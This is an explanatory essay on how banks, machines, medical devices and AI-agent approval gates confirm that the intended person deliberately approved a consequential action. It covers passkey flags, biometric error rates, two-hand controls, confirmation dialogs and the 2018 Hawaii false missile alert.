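# How automated systems confirm that the right person meant a consequential action

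## What does a confirmation have to establish?

A confirmation is a step that a person must complete before a system carries out an action. For example, a hospital pain pump releases a dose of opioid after the patient presses a button, a bank sends a large payment after the customer approves it on a phone, and a coding assistant deletes a database after a developer clicks "approve". Designers require confirmation for consequential actions, meaning actions whose harm is large or hard to undo. They usually want the decision to come from a particular person, the intended actor. This is the patient rather than a visitor at the bedside in the first example, and the account holder rather than whoever picked up the phone in the second.

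The coding assistant is an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks and has some freedom to choose its steps. Writers on agents often speak loosely of a "human in the loop". Forkast, a trade news site, applies the phrase to approval gates, where the system stops and waits for a person; monitoring, where a person watches and can step in; and override authority, where the system runs largely on its own and a person can redirect it or shut it down. Only the approval gate involves a confirmation. In that strict sense, a human is in the loop when the action cannot run until a person acts.

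Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes its approval process in *Human in the Loop*. The software checks each tool call before it runs. If the call is already allowed or trusted, it goes ahead at once. Otherwise, the agent pauses until a person answers; approval runs the call and refusal cancels it. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, also recommends that organisations log each approval with the time and the reviewer's identity.

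A log entry reading "approved, J. Smith, 14:02", or the green tick that goes with it, looks like a single fact. It can stand for as many as six claims:

1. **Someone acted.** A person physically did something, so the signal did not come from software or a fault.
2. **It was this person.** The one who acted was the intended actor.
3. **They had authority.** The rules that govern the action allowed this person to approve it.
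4. **They acted deliberately.** The press or tap was no accident, and the person meant it as a response to the request.
5. **They knew what they approved.** The person understood which action would follow, with what contents and what effect.
6. **They were competent and free from pressure.** Illness, drugs, confusion or another person's threats had not taken the decision out of their hands.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A visitor who presses a sleeping patient's pump button may act deliberately and know what the button does, but she is the wrong person. A dismissed employee whose login still works is the right person but has no authority. The first claim can also fail. If an agent's tool call ran because somebody had trusted the tool last month, no human acted at the time, although the log may wrongly record the call as human-approved.

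Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, makes a similar distinction for AI agents. In his example, an agent is about to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. The system matches a biometric sample to an employee's stored template and marks the transfer as human-approved. But an attacker could have replayed or injected the sample, so the match alone does not prove that the employee was at the desk. Even an employee who was there may not have approved sending this file to this recipient. Gervais runs a technology company, and his article is an opinion piece that presents no data, but the technical standards he draws on support the distinction.

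### Presence, verification and intent

The main standard for passkeys is WebAuthn, whose Level 3 version the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted as a Recommendation on 25 August 2026. A passkey is a cryptographic credential that replaces a password. It consists of a private key, which stays under the control of an authenticator (a phone, a laptop or a small hardware key), and a matching public key, which the website stores. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) sets out what happens at each login:

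- The website sends a random challenge.
- The browser packages the challenge with the address of the site that made the request and passes a hash of the package, a short digital fingerprint, to the authenticator.
- The authenticator obtains a gesture from the user, adds some data of its own and signs the whole with the private key.
- The website checks the signature against the public key on file.

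The authenticator's own data can be as short as 37 bytes, most of which identify the website. One byte holds a set of yes-or-no flags, and two of those flags carry nearly all the information the website receives about the user.

One flag records the result of a user presence test, which W3C defines as an interaction with the authenticator, typically a touch, that yields a yes or no. The test involves no biometric comparison or secret, so anyone's touch can pass it. A positive result therefore supports only the claim that someone acted.

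The other flag reports user verification, a local check by PIN, password or biometric. This is limited evidence about which person acted. The check happens inside the authenticator, and the website receives only the result, which by itself does not show whether the user typed a PIN or offered a fingerprint. The website does not learn the user's name either. According to W3C, verification on two or more occasions with the same passkey indicates that the same user was present each time, but the standard treats several people who share an authenticator as one user. If a couple have both enrolled fingerprints on a tablet, or both know its PIN, the bank cannot tell them apart.

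The first time a passkey reports that it has verified the user, the website has no established reason to trust that check. W3C therefore tells sites not to count the report as an authentication factor until they have obtained other proof of equivalent strength. After that, the report supports the claim that the user is the same person who set up the passkey.

W3C's standard describes consent in stronger terms than any of this. It treats the signature made at login as the authenticator's assertion that the user "has consented to a specific transaction", and its glossary defines user consent as agreement that "encompasses reading and understanding prompts". But an authenticator can't observe reading or understanding; it registers a touch or a successful match. Another passage in the glossary is more cautiously worded, describing the gesture as "often employed to indicate" consent. It is safer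 to read the gesture this way, as a sign from which a website may infer consent if it has other grounds for the inference.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a separate term, *authentication intent*, for part of the gap. According to *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4; Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), a login process demonstrates authentication intent if it requires the person to respond explicitly to each request. This is meant to guard against malware, which could in principle use a hardware key left in a laptop's USB port to sign requests without the owner knowing. A key that signs only after someone pushes its button is much harder to misuse in this way. Typing a one-time code also counts as an explicit response, and re-entering the PIN that activates the authenticator can too. WebAuthn's presence flag also supports authentication intent.

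A biometric match does not always establish intent. The standard's example is face recognition. A phone's front camera can capture its owner's face whenever the owner looks at the screen, so a match shows only that the owner was in front of the phone, which would probably be true even if they hadn't meant to confirm anything. Temoshok and colleagues require an explicit mechanism in such cases, such as tapping a physical or on-screen button. For a similar reason, they generally require the biometric or PIN step to be separate from unlocking the phone, although the person may use the same finger or PIN for both.

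Authentication intent is only the intent to identify oneself. Someone who taps "continue" to sign in has fully shown that intent, but has not approved any action the system takes next.

### One bank transfer, six claims

Suppose Ruth, the treasurer of a village choir, uses the bank's app on her phone to send £4,000 from the choir's account to a builder who repaired the rehearsal hall. The app displays the payment, Ruth taps "approve" and puts her finger on the sensor, and the bank stores a signed record with both flags set.

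The easiest claim to support is that *someone acted*. The presence flag is direct evidence of a physical interaction if the authenticator is sound. W3C notes that an authenticator may be separate high-security hardware or part of the browser, in which case its data may deserve no more trust than the browser's own. A bank that cares about the difference can ask for attestation, a signed statement about the authenticator's make and properties.

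The bank's evidence for the claim that *it was Ruth* is the fingerprint match. Biometric systems make errors at measurable rates, but even a correct match may not come from Ruth. If her husband has enrolled his finger on the same phone, his touch produces the same flag as hers. Ruth may even have asked him to approve the payment while she was driving. Temoshok and colleagues say that a determined user can share any authenticator, and that very few technical controls can detect or prevent deliberate sharing. Their assurance levels protect against credential theft rather than sharing. To be more confident that it was Ruth, the bank would need evidence from outside the phone, such as a call with a member of staff who knows her.

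The evidence of *authority* comes from the bank's list of signatories and limits, not from the phone. If the choir's agreement with the bank requires two officers for any payment above £2,000, Ruth cannot approve this one alone, even if her fingerprint matches. The list is also only as accurate as its last update. If Ruth stepped down on Monday and the bank has not yet heard, her passkey still works on Tuesday. W3C's WebAuthn standard defines an account as a mapping between credentials and resources, and leaves the website to maintain and authorise it.

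How well an approval shows that Ruth *acted deliberately* depends on the gesture the app requires. If a face match alone counted as approval, Ruth could have approved the payment just by looking at the screen to read it. The separate tap prevents that, and the fingerprint after it makes an accident even less likely. She could still have tapped the wrong button when aiming for "edit", and she might have mistaken the fingerprint prompt for a routine login, which uses the same movement.

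The claim that she *knew what she approved* requires evidence of what the screen showed. The bank can record the payee and amount that the app displayed, and it can use a technical link called binding to make the approval valid only for those details. Together, these let the bank show that it executed the payment using the details it showed her. They don't show that she read the details, and reading them may not be enough. If a criminal has changed the account number on the builder's invoice, Ruth can check every digit on the screen against the invoice, find that they match, and approve a payment to the wrong person.

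The law on disputed payments makes some of the same distinctions, treating consent and authentication as separate questions. In an answer on the EU's payment rules, the European Banking Authority (EBA) quotes one article under which a payment without the payer's consent counts as unauthorised, and another under which the bank must prove that it authenticated a disputed payment. In the UK, regulation 75 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017, headed *Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* (2023), goes further. If Ruth denies having authorised the transfer, the bank must prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment and that no technical breakdown affected it. Even then, the recorded use of her payment instrument is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that she authorised it, or that she was fraudulent or grossly negligent, so a court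 or an ombudsman may want more evidence than the signed record.

The remaining claim is that Ruth was *competent and free from pressure*. No login technology measures this. A passkey produces the same signature even if she has early dementia, a relative is standing over her, or a caller claiming to be from the bank's fraud team has kept her on the line for an hour. Gervais accepts the same limit for AI agents, writing that even a well-designed approval process cannot prove understanding or freedom from coercion. Relevant evidence comes from people and circumstances. A trained member of staff might ask her who suggested the payment, or a doctor might assess her capacity. A payment unlike any she has made before might justify a delay. These checks are slow, and a calm customer whom a fraudster has coached could get through most of them.

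In authorised push payment fraud, criminals persuade the victim to make the transfer. Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* gives 248,070 UK cases and £576.4 million in losses for 2025, using data collected by the banks' trade body. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports that these losses rose 19 per cent in a year, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell 5 per cent to £703.4 million. About 45 per cent of the money therefore went in payments that the real customer made. The number of victims is less certain, because UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts affected cards or accounts, not people. The report also gives losses gross, and the totals do not separate victims under pressure from victims who calmly believed a false story, which is a failure of knowledge. A better fingerprint sensor would have stopped very few payments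 of either kind, because the real customer was the one using it.

European lawmakers have approached the problem mainly by assigning liability and limiting harm. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* summarises an agreement of November 2025 that does not yet apply. Under the agreement, a payment that a fraudster starts or alters counts as unauthorised, and the provider bears the full amount. A separate rule requires the provider to fully refund a customer who approves a payment because a scammer posed as the provider's employee, as long as the customer reports the fraud to the police and informs the provider. The agreement also requires providers to offer spending limits and the receiving provider to freeze transactions it finds suspicious.

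## How can a control tell a deliberate act from a slip?

Factory engineers had to deal with the fourth claim, that the person acted deliberately, long before banks did. A stamping press comes down whether somebody pushes the button on purpose or just leans on it. Engineers usually make the machine respond only to a movement that people rarely make by accident. How well this works depends on the kind of error.

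The psychologist Donald Norman, in *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), separates slips from mistakes. In a slip, the person means to do the right thing but does something else, as when Ruth reaches for "edit" and hits "approve". In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but it was the wrong thing, as when Ruth pays a criminal because he altered the builder's invoice.

Slips come in several kinds. In what Norman calls a capture error, a familiar routine takes over from a less familiar one, as when someone who means to stop at the chemist drives straight home. In a description error, the person performs the right action on the wrong object, often because the two objects look alike or are side by side. In a mode error, a control does different things in different states and the person is mistaken about the current state, as when a developer types a command into the live system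 thinking it is the test system.

A control detects only movement. Designers can make slips less likely by requiring a movement that a stray hand won't produce. This does little to prevent mistakes, because a mistaken person will willingly make whatever movement the control requires.

### Presses and robots

The simplest device is the guarded switch, which sits under a hinged cover that the operator must lift first. The cover keeps a falling tool or an elbow from triggering the switch. It is much less useful against a description error in a row of identical switches, because an operator who has picked the wrong switch will lift its cover too.

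A two-hand control makes the operator hold down two buttons, one with each hand, to start a dangerous movement and keep it going. The international standard for these controls, *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13851, 2019), requires the signal to the machine to end when the operator releases either button. The control's main purpose is to keep the operator's hands on the buttons, where they can't be under the press. It therefore protects only the person using it, and not a colleague who reaches in from the side.

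Operators in a hurry have an obvious way round this, which is to tape one button down and work with the other. The standard defines three types of device, and they differ in how they respond to that:

- **Type I** requires both buttons at once but sets no limit on the time between the two presses. If the tape holds, the operator has a one-button machine.
- **Type II** also requires the operator to release both buttons before each new start. A taped button then allows one cycle at most.
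- **Type III** adds a time limit. The second press must follow the first within half a second; otherwise the machine gets no signal, and the operator has to release both buttons and begin again. A button taped down beforehand prevents even the first cycle.

The half-second limit also makes an accidental start less likely, because two separate bumps would have to happen at almost the same time. ISO also requires every type to resist other ways of cheating, such as pressing one button with a hand and the other with the elbow of the same arm. ISO leaves the choice of type for each machine to a risk assessment, and advises particular care before choosing type I.

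A technician who programs a robot arm often stands within its reach, holding a control panel called a teach pendant. A single confirmation at the start wouldn't help much if the arm then swung the wrong way. So the pendant has an enabling switch, and the arm can move only while the technician holds that switch.

An early enabling switch had two positions, on when squeezed and off when released. Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* explains that this protects only people who let go when frightened, and many people instinctively grip harder. A three-position switch permits motion when squeezed moderately to the middle position, and stops it when released or squeezed past the middle. IDEC, which makes these switches, gives the same two reflexes as the reason for the third position in *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*. Because either reflex stops the robot, the design doesn't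 depend on how common each one is.

*Operation of enabling switches*, a manufacturer's manual, quotes the rule in the American robot safety standard, R15.06: holding the switch in its middle position permits motion, and releasing it or squeezing it further must stop the robot. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, a 2025 edition of R15.06 has replaced the 2012 one and matches the international robot standard, ISO 10218. The first part of that standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has a clause on the enabling function and cites a separate technical standard for three-position switches. Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Installation* describes a current pendant that allows motion only while the operator keeps a controlled grip.

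An enabling switch can limit the harm from a wrong command, but it does not prevent the command itself. If the technician means to move the arm left and presses right, the arm goes right until her startled reaction stops it. This protection works only if the mistake becomes apparent while she is still holding the switch. A hold-to-run control works on a similar principle, because the machine moves only while the operator presses the control.

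### Making a click harder

A tap on a screen takes almost no effort, so software designers add effort. Three methods are common, and each guards against a different kind of error.

With *hold-to-activate*, the user keeps a finger on the button for a second or two while a ring fills up, and lifting the finger early cancels the action. This keeps a brush or double tap from triggering it. As with the robot technician's grip, letting go stops the action, but usually only if the user does so before it starts.

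*Typed confirmation* is meant to catch the description error. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, asks owners to type a project's name before deleting it. If an owner has opened the wrong project but types the intended project's name from memory, the names won't match and GitHub won't delete anything. If he copies the name from the screen, he can enter the wrong one without noticing. Some systems ask only for a fixed word such as "DELETE", which shows that the user knew something would be deleted, but not whether he had the right thing in mind.

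With a *forced delay*, the system keeps the button inactive for a few seconds, or accepts the instruction and waits before carrying it out. Even a short delay catches a click that lands on a dialog box because it appeared under the cursor. The other two methods catch few mistakes, but a delay of hours can catch some because new information may arrive in the meantime. If the bank held Ruth's £4,000 overnight, the real builder might ring to ask where his money was. However, the delay also holds up every correct instruction, and in an emergency that could be worse than the error.

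All three methods depend on the input coming from a person, but malicious software with enough control over a phone can imitate a long press or fill in a text box. Apple addresses this with a feature it calls secure intent. Its *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave, a security processor separate from the one that runs the apps. On an iPhone with face recognition, the owner double-presses the side button to approve an Apple Pay purchase. The signal bypasses the operating system, and Apple designed the link so that even software with the highest privileges cannot fake a press.

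*‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, explains that an on-screen button would not have been secure enough because anything on the screen is only as secure as the operating system that draws it. The double press also supplies the deliberate gesture that a face match lacks. On devices with a fingerprint sensor, the scan both identifies the user and serves as the deliberate gesture.

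Secure intent therefore stops forged presses, not slips or mistakes by the owner. Even if the hardware works as Apple describes, it protects only the press. The prompt for that press still comes from the ordinary user interface.

### Why "Are you sure?" catches so little

Most confirmations require no special hardware or typing. The person answers "Are you sure?" by choosing one of two buttons. This catches stray clicks, where the person never meant to start the action, but it handles nearly all other mistakes badly.

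Norman gives the example of a user who tells a computer to delete a file, confirms, and then realises that it was the wrong file. When the computer asked him to confirm, he was thinking about whether he wanted to delete a file, which he did, and he didn't check its name. A confirmation question can therefore miss a slip in which the user picks the wrong object. It is even less likely to catch a mistake, because someone who holds a false belief is usually sure of it, and the question gives them no new fact that might change their mind.

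Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, argued in *The Humane Interface* (2000) that people who repeat a sequence of actions stop attending to the separate steps. If deleting a file always means pressing "delete" and then "yes", the two presses soon become a single action, and users confirm before considering the question, even when they pressed "delete" by mistake. On this view, a confirmation that always takes the same answer soon becomes useless, however careful its wording.

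A system could break the habit by changing the required answer each time, for example by asking for a different word from the file. The user would then have to pay attention, but mostly to finding the word, which doesn't prompt them to consider whether to delete the file.

Raskin's argument is strongest for things people do every day. Someone who closes a bank account once in ten years hasn't made the confirmation part of a habit, and may well stop and read it. This is a reason to keep confirmations rare, though only measurement can show how quickly attention fades with repetition.

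Norman and Raskin both preferred undo to confirmation. The computer carries out the deletion at once but keeps the file so the user can get it back. With a confirmation, users have to judge the action before they have seen any result, while undo lets them act after they notice something is wrong, so it works for mistakes as well as slips. It also adds no extra step on the many occasions when the user was right the first time.

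Undo works only if the person notices the error while the system still has the earlier state and before anyone else has acted on the result. Email services that offer to "undo" a sent message generally meet the last condition by holding the message for several seconds before sending it, so the feature is a delay that doesn't make the user wait. A few seconds is long enough to notice a wrong address, but seldom long enough to discover that the message is based on a false rumour.

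Some actions cannot be undone, such as delivering a dose of opioid through a pump or sending a government warning to a million people. Designers still need a confirmation for these actions, which are also the ones where a mistake does the most harm.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. A warning officer at the state's emergency management agency had sent the alert during a drill, after the software asked him to confirm it. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

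The night supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor mistakenly thought the drill was only for the outgoing staff and was not in position to supervise. At 8:05 the night supervisor telephoned the watch centre, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill", contrary to the agency's script for drills.

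Three officers heard the call over a loudspeaker. The one at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and that he believed the threat was real. He opened a drop-down menu that listed live and test alerts together and chose the live missile alert. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" He clicked "yes", and the alert went out at 8:07.

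The first official account described a slip. Fortune's *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say* (2018) quotes the governor as saying that an employee had "pushed the wrong button". The officer's statement instead describes a mistake, and DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* pointed out the contradiction when the FCC's findings appeared.

There is some reason to be cautious about the officer's account. He refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said the investigators could not fully judge whether he was telling the truth, although he had correctly remembered the odd sentence in the recording. The state's own investigator, Oliveira (2018), found in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* that everyone else in the room had clearly heard "exercise", and reported colleagues' statements that this officer had confused drills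 with real events at least twice before. That history makes him seem a poor choice for the terminal, but it also supports his claim that he mistook the drill for a real event. The FCC's final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*, states without qualification that he believed the threat was real.

If so, the confirmation worked as its designers intended. An authorised officer, logged in and at his post, meant to send a live missile alert, chose it and confirmed it. The first five of the claims about Ruth's payment all held for his alert. He was wrong about whether a missile was coming, and the confirmation did not check that.

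The prompt was poor in any case. Wiley reported that it used the same words for tests and live alerts and did not show the message again before sending. Oliveira found records of 26 earlier practice runs by the agency's warning staff. If those runs ended with the same question and the same "yes", they would have reinforced the habit Raskin described. Oliveira recommended that the prompt name the action and ask whether the officer wanted to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". In its final recommendations, reproduced in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), the FCC also called for specific wording and for separating live alerts from tests.

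These sensible changes might well have stopped someone who had picked the wrong menu item, but an officer who thought a missile was coming would have read the new question and clicked "yes" to that too.

A second person would have had a better chance of stopping the alert. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testified for the FCC that requiring another warning officer to sign off would have prevented it, because only one employee thought the event was real. This seems right for that morning, but it depends on the second officer having better information than the first. Two officers who had both missed the word "exercise" could still have confirmed the alert. Hawaii's emergency management agency has since required two officers to validate every alert and every test.

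The agency could not undo the alert once it was out. At 8:12 it issued a cancellation, which stopped equipment from repeating the message but did not remove it from phones or tell anyone they were safe. The agency posted its first public denial on social media at 8:20 and sent a correction through the alert system at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alarm. Staff had no correction prepared, and according to Oliveira they wrongly believed they had to consult the federal emergency agency before issuing one. One branch of the agency had already identified the need for an "all clear" message, and Oliveira concluded that developing it in the preceding two months would have prevented the delay.

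## What does a biometric check prove about who acted?

Nobody disputed which officer had clicked "yes" in Hawaii. A bank that receives a payment approved on a customer's phone has less evidence about who acted, and the main evidence is often a fingerprint or face match. A match means the finger or face at the sensor closely resembled one that somebody enrolled earlier. This is strong evidence against a stranger having picked up the phone and approved the payment, but much weaker evidence that the owner was willing, awake or even aware of it.

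### From finger to decision

A fingerprint check has six steps:

1. At enrolment, the owner places a finger on the sensor while setting up the device.
2. The device turns the scan into a template, a compact mathematical description of the finger, and stores it.
3. When an app later asks for a check, the sensor takes a live sample, meaning a new scan.
4. Software compares the sample with the template and calculates a similarity score.
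5. The software compares the score with a threshold that the designers have set.
6. If the score reaches the threshold, the device accepts the user. Otherwise it refuses.

Face recognition follows the same steps with a different sensor. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, an iPhone projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to build a depth map, takes an infrared image, and compares a mathematical version of both with the enrolled one. For fingerprints, the phone stores a map of the ridges without the detail needed to reconstruct the print. The map also contains no identity information, so a match shows that somebody enrolled this finger, but not whose finger it is.

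Two scans of the same finger are never identical. The finger may be damp, or turned further to one side than last time. Temoshok and colleagues explain that designers need a threshold for how similar two scans must be to count as a match because of this variation, which leads to two kinds of error. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons of a person with their own record that the system wrongly rejects.

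Raising the threshold makes it harder for a stranger to pass, but it also rejects more of the owner's poor scans. NIST's *PFT III Datasets* reports this effect for one fingerprint algorithm on prints from the Arizona Department of Public Safety. When the threshold let through 1 in 100 comparisons between different people, the algorithm rejected 0.35 per cent of genuine comparisons. It rejected 0.40 per cent at 1 in 1,000 and 0.45 per cent at 1 in 10,000. Cutting false matches a hundredfold therefore added one refusal per thousand genuine comparisons. Temoshok and colleagues note that designers tend to favour a low false match rate because people who are wrongly refused can often try again or use another method.

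Scan quality can matter far more than the threshold. NIST compared twelve capture devices at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. One had a false non-match rate of 3.47 per cent, while none of the others exceeded 0.53 per cent. When NIST reduced the resolution of images from one of the better devices from 1,000 pixels per inch to 100, the false non-match rate rose from 0.12 per cent to 81 per cent.

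### Current error rates

NIST tests algorithms on stored images and does not test finished products such as phones. NIST's *MINEX III Compliant Submissions* lists fingerprint algorithms that met the agency's requirements, which excludes the weakest ones. For faces, Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises NIST's results as of October 2026. Neurotechnology sells one of the ranked algorithms, but it also reports the best competing result and the median across developers.

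| Images compared | False match rate | False non-match rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prints of one finger | 1 in 10,000 or lower | 0.18% to 1.96%, depending on the algorithm | NIST |
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | Best 0.20%, median 0.44% | Neurotechnology |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | Best 0.14%, median 0.78% | Neurotechnology |
| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | Best 3.34%, median 13.17% | Neurotechnology |

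The kiosk photos are hard to match because no staff supervise the camera, so many faces tilt downwards and some are partly out of the frame. The median algorithm rejected more than one genuine traveller in eight. Someone approving a payment in bed may hold their head more like a traveller at a kiosk than a person in a mugshot, but phones have their own infrared cameras, so none of these figures applies directly to phones.

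Device makers tend to advertise the false match rate. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's device at less than 1 in 50,000 by fingerprint and less than 1 in 1 million by face. It gives no rate for wrongly refusing the owner, so readers can't tell how many false rejections Apple accepted to reach those figures. The chance of a false fingerprint match increases as the owner enrols more fingers, because a stranger's finger has more templates to match. With five enrolled, Apple's figure rises to 1 in 10,000.

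Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate below 5 per cent. The required false match rate used to be 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. The standard's test for false matches uses "zero-effort impostors", people who present their own finger or face without trying to imitate anyone. The rate therefore doesn't cover a thief who holds up a photograph of the owner, or any case where the finger really is the owner's.

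### A day at a small bank

Suppose a small bank receives 800 genuine payment approvals a day by fingerprint, and the false non-match rate is 2 per cent, about the top of NIST's range. The system refuses 16 of the approvals (800 × 0.02). Most of these customers will try again and succeed, but the refusals won't be spread evenly among customers. A bricklayer with worn fingertips might fail several times in a row, while most customers rarely notice a problem.

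Suppose also that ten people a day try their own finger on somebody else's phone. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the system would accept about one of them every 1,000 days (10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 a day). The bank could fairly report that fingerprints had almost eliminated this kind of fraud.

Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's phone and presses the owner's finger to the sensor. If the scan is as good as usual, the finger will match about 98 per cent of the time, and the bank counts each match as a correct acceptance. If this happened to one customer a month, the bank would accept about 12 such payments a year, compared with about one false match every three years.

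The once-a-month figure is invented, and published error rates can't provide a real one because they count only comparison errors. But systems accept a stranger's finger so rarely that misuse of correct matches could be uncommon and still happen many times more often. The published rates therefore probably omit the most common failures. UK losses to authorised push payment fraud are consistent with this.

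The false-match rate for a random person may be the wrong one to use. The people who can most easily reach a phone are usually those who live with its owner, and some of them look like the owner. Apple says a false face match is more likely with twins and siblings who resemble the user, and with children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed.

### A true match without the owner's decision

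The fingerprint sensor on an Apple device usually keeps working while its owner sleeps. The device requires its passcode after a restart, after 48 hours without being unlocked, or when the owner has not entered the passcode for six and a half days and has not unlocked it with a fingerprint or face for four hours. Only the last rule is likely to take effect overnight, and it doesn't protect someone who entered the passcode yesterday.

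An owner who is worried that someone else might press their finger to the sensor can hold down a volume button and the sleep button for two seconds and then press "cancel", which makes the phone require the passcode. This stops anyone from using the owner's finger while they sleep. It helps less against coercion, because a person who will force someone's finger onto a sensor may also force them to reveal the passcode.

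A biometric match is harder to interpret when someone helps the person use the sensor. A woman with a tremor might ask her carer to steady her hand on the sensor so that she can pay a bill. Another carer might place the hand of a man with dementia on the sensor to make a payment without asking him. Both scans produce a true match, so the bank would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as a conversation with the customer while the carer is out of the room. Forbidding all help would shut out people who can't use the sensor alone. A fingerprint button on a pain pump would have the same weakness, because a visitor could press a sleeping patient's finger against it.

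When an enrolled relative, such as Ruth's husband, passes the check, error rates don't count that as a false match either. His touch passes about as often as hers, however strict the threshold, and his enrolment only slightly raises a stranger's chance of a false match.

### Attention checks and liveness detection

Before accepting a match, Apple's face recognition checks that the user's eyes are open and their attention is directed at the device. This should normally stop someone from unlocking the phone by holding it up to its sleeping owner's face. A glance alone does not establish intent, although Apple describes the check as confirming "attention and intent to unlock". The check also passes if the owner is confused, or is looking at the phone because someone has threatened them.

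Some owners don't have this protection. The phone turns the attention check off when VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, is active, since a blind person may be unable to direct their gaze at a screen. A sleeping owner who uses VoiceOver therefore has less protection than one who doesn't. Owners can also turn the check off themselves. Face recognition with a mask on, however, always requires it.

Apple describes no such check for its fingerprint sensor. The touch is meant to both identify the owner and show intent, which is reasonable as long as the owner moves the finger. If someone else moves it, the sensor still matches the owner's fingerprint, but the touch doesn't show the owner's intent. Fingerprints therefore protect less well than face matching against misuse during sleep, even though a face match needs a separate tap to show intent.

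*Liveness detection* tests whether a sample comes from a living person at that moment, rather than from a photograph, a mask or an artificial finger. Attackers can make such imitations because, as Temoshok and colleagues point out, faces and fingerprints are not secrets. Anyone can photograph a face, and people leave prints on the things they touch. The standard requires liveness detection for face recognition, recommends it for fingerprints and irises, and does not allow voice comparison.

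The standard recommends that a system accept fewer than 7 per cent of such imitations in testing. That limit is 700 times the highest permitted false match rate, so a system could meet both limits and still be far more likely to accept a good imitation of the owner's finger than a stranger's real one. Liveness detection doesn't help when the owner is asleep or acting under threat, because her finger is alive in both cases.

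An attacker can also use an injection attack, which bypasses the sensor and feeds a recorded or synthetic sample straight into the system. A liveness test that relies on the sensor may then never run. Systems can defend against this by verifying where the data came from. In Apple devices, each built-in fingerprint sensor has a secret key shared only with the Secure Enclave in the same device. The two use this key to set up encryption for the scans, so the main processor can pass the scans along but can't read them. For faces, the camera randomizes the order of its images and depth maps and signs them, which makes an old recording hard to reuse.

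Temoshok and colleagues recommend that anyone relying on a biometric check also assess the sensor's integrity. They prefer comparing the biometric on the user's own device, since an attack on a central server could affect many more people. These measures give the bank better grounds to believe that a real finger was on a real sensor a moment ago. The measures don't provide evidence of what the person decided, and the same limit applies to products that use biometrics to approve the actions of AI agents.

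### Who gets refused

In 2019, NIST reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it studied were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, showing how both error rates vary by age, sex and race.

Age can affect how often face recognition refuses the right person. SAFR's *Does face recognition accuracy vary with age?*, a vendor's page that reproduces a NIST graph, reports more false non-matches for children aged five and under. This matters to a designer who wants to use face recognition on a children's ward. In general, the choice of algorithm affects false non-matches more than a person's demographic group does, according to Verihubs, another vendor, which draws on a 2022 NIST report.

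False match rates vary much more between groups. In an example from Verihubs, the same threshold produced a false match rate of 1 in 25,000 for one group and about 1 in 35 for another. People in the second group would have very little protection against a stranger of similar age and background.

Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. They also require a single fixed threshold, because they consider it infeasible to change the threshold for each group. Designers must therefore make the threshold strict enough for the group with the most false matches, which can increase refusals for everybody else unless the designers find a better algorithm.

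How often a fingerprint check refuses the right person depends partly on which finger they use. In NIST's Arizona data, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the algorithm rejected 0.35 per cent of genuine comparisons for the right thumb and 0.64 per cent for the left little finger. Combining the scores of both index fingers reduced the rejection rate to 0.13 per cent. A system that asks for both index fingers would therefore refuse fewer people, but someone with only one hand free couldn't use it.

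### The PIN behind the fingerprint

Some people will never get a reliable match, whatever the threshold. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require every service that uses biometrics to offer a non-biometric option. They also require a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try after five failures in a row, or ten if the system has adequate liveness detection. After 50 failures, or 100 with liveness detection, the system must disable the biometric and offer another method if the user has one set up.

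Devices that accept a biometric usually accept a PIN or passcode too. On Apple's devices, users can choose the passcode at any time, and must use it after five failed matches. An attacker can therefore skip the fingerprint sensor and try the passcode. A bank may not know which method was used, because WebAuthn's verification flag is the same for both.

The web edition of NIST's guideline requires a PIN used in this way to have at least four characters and recommends six. It allows no more than ten wrong entries in a row. Someone with ten tries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit one. Real PINs are easier to guess because people choose birthdays and simple sequences, and NIST recommends a blocklist of common choices such as 123456. The limit on wrong entries doesn't stop a relative who has watched the owner type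 the PIN.

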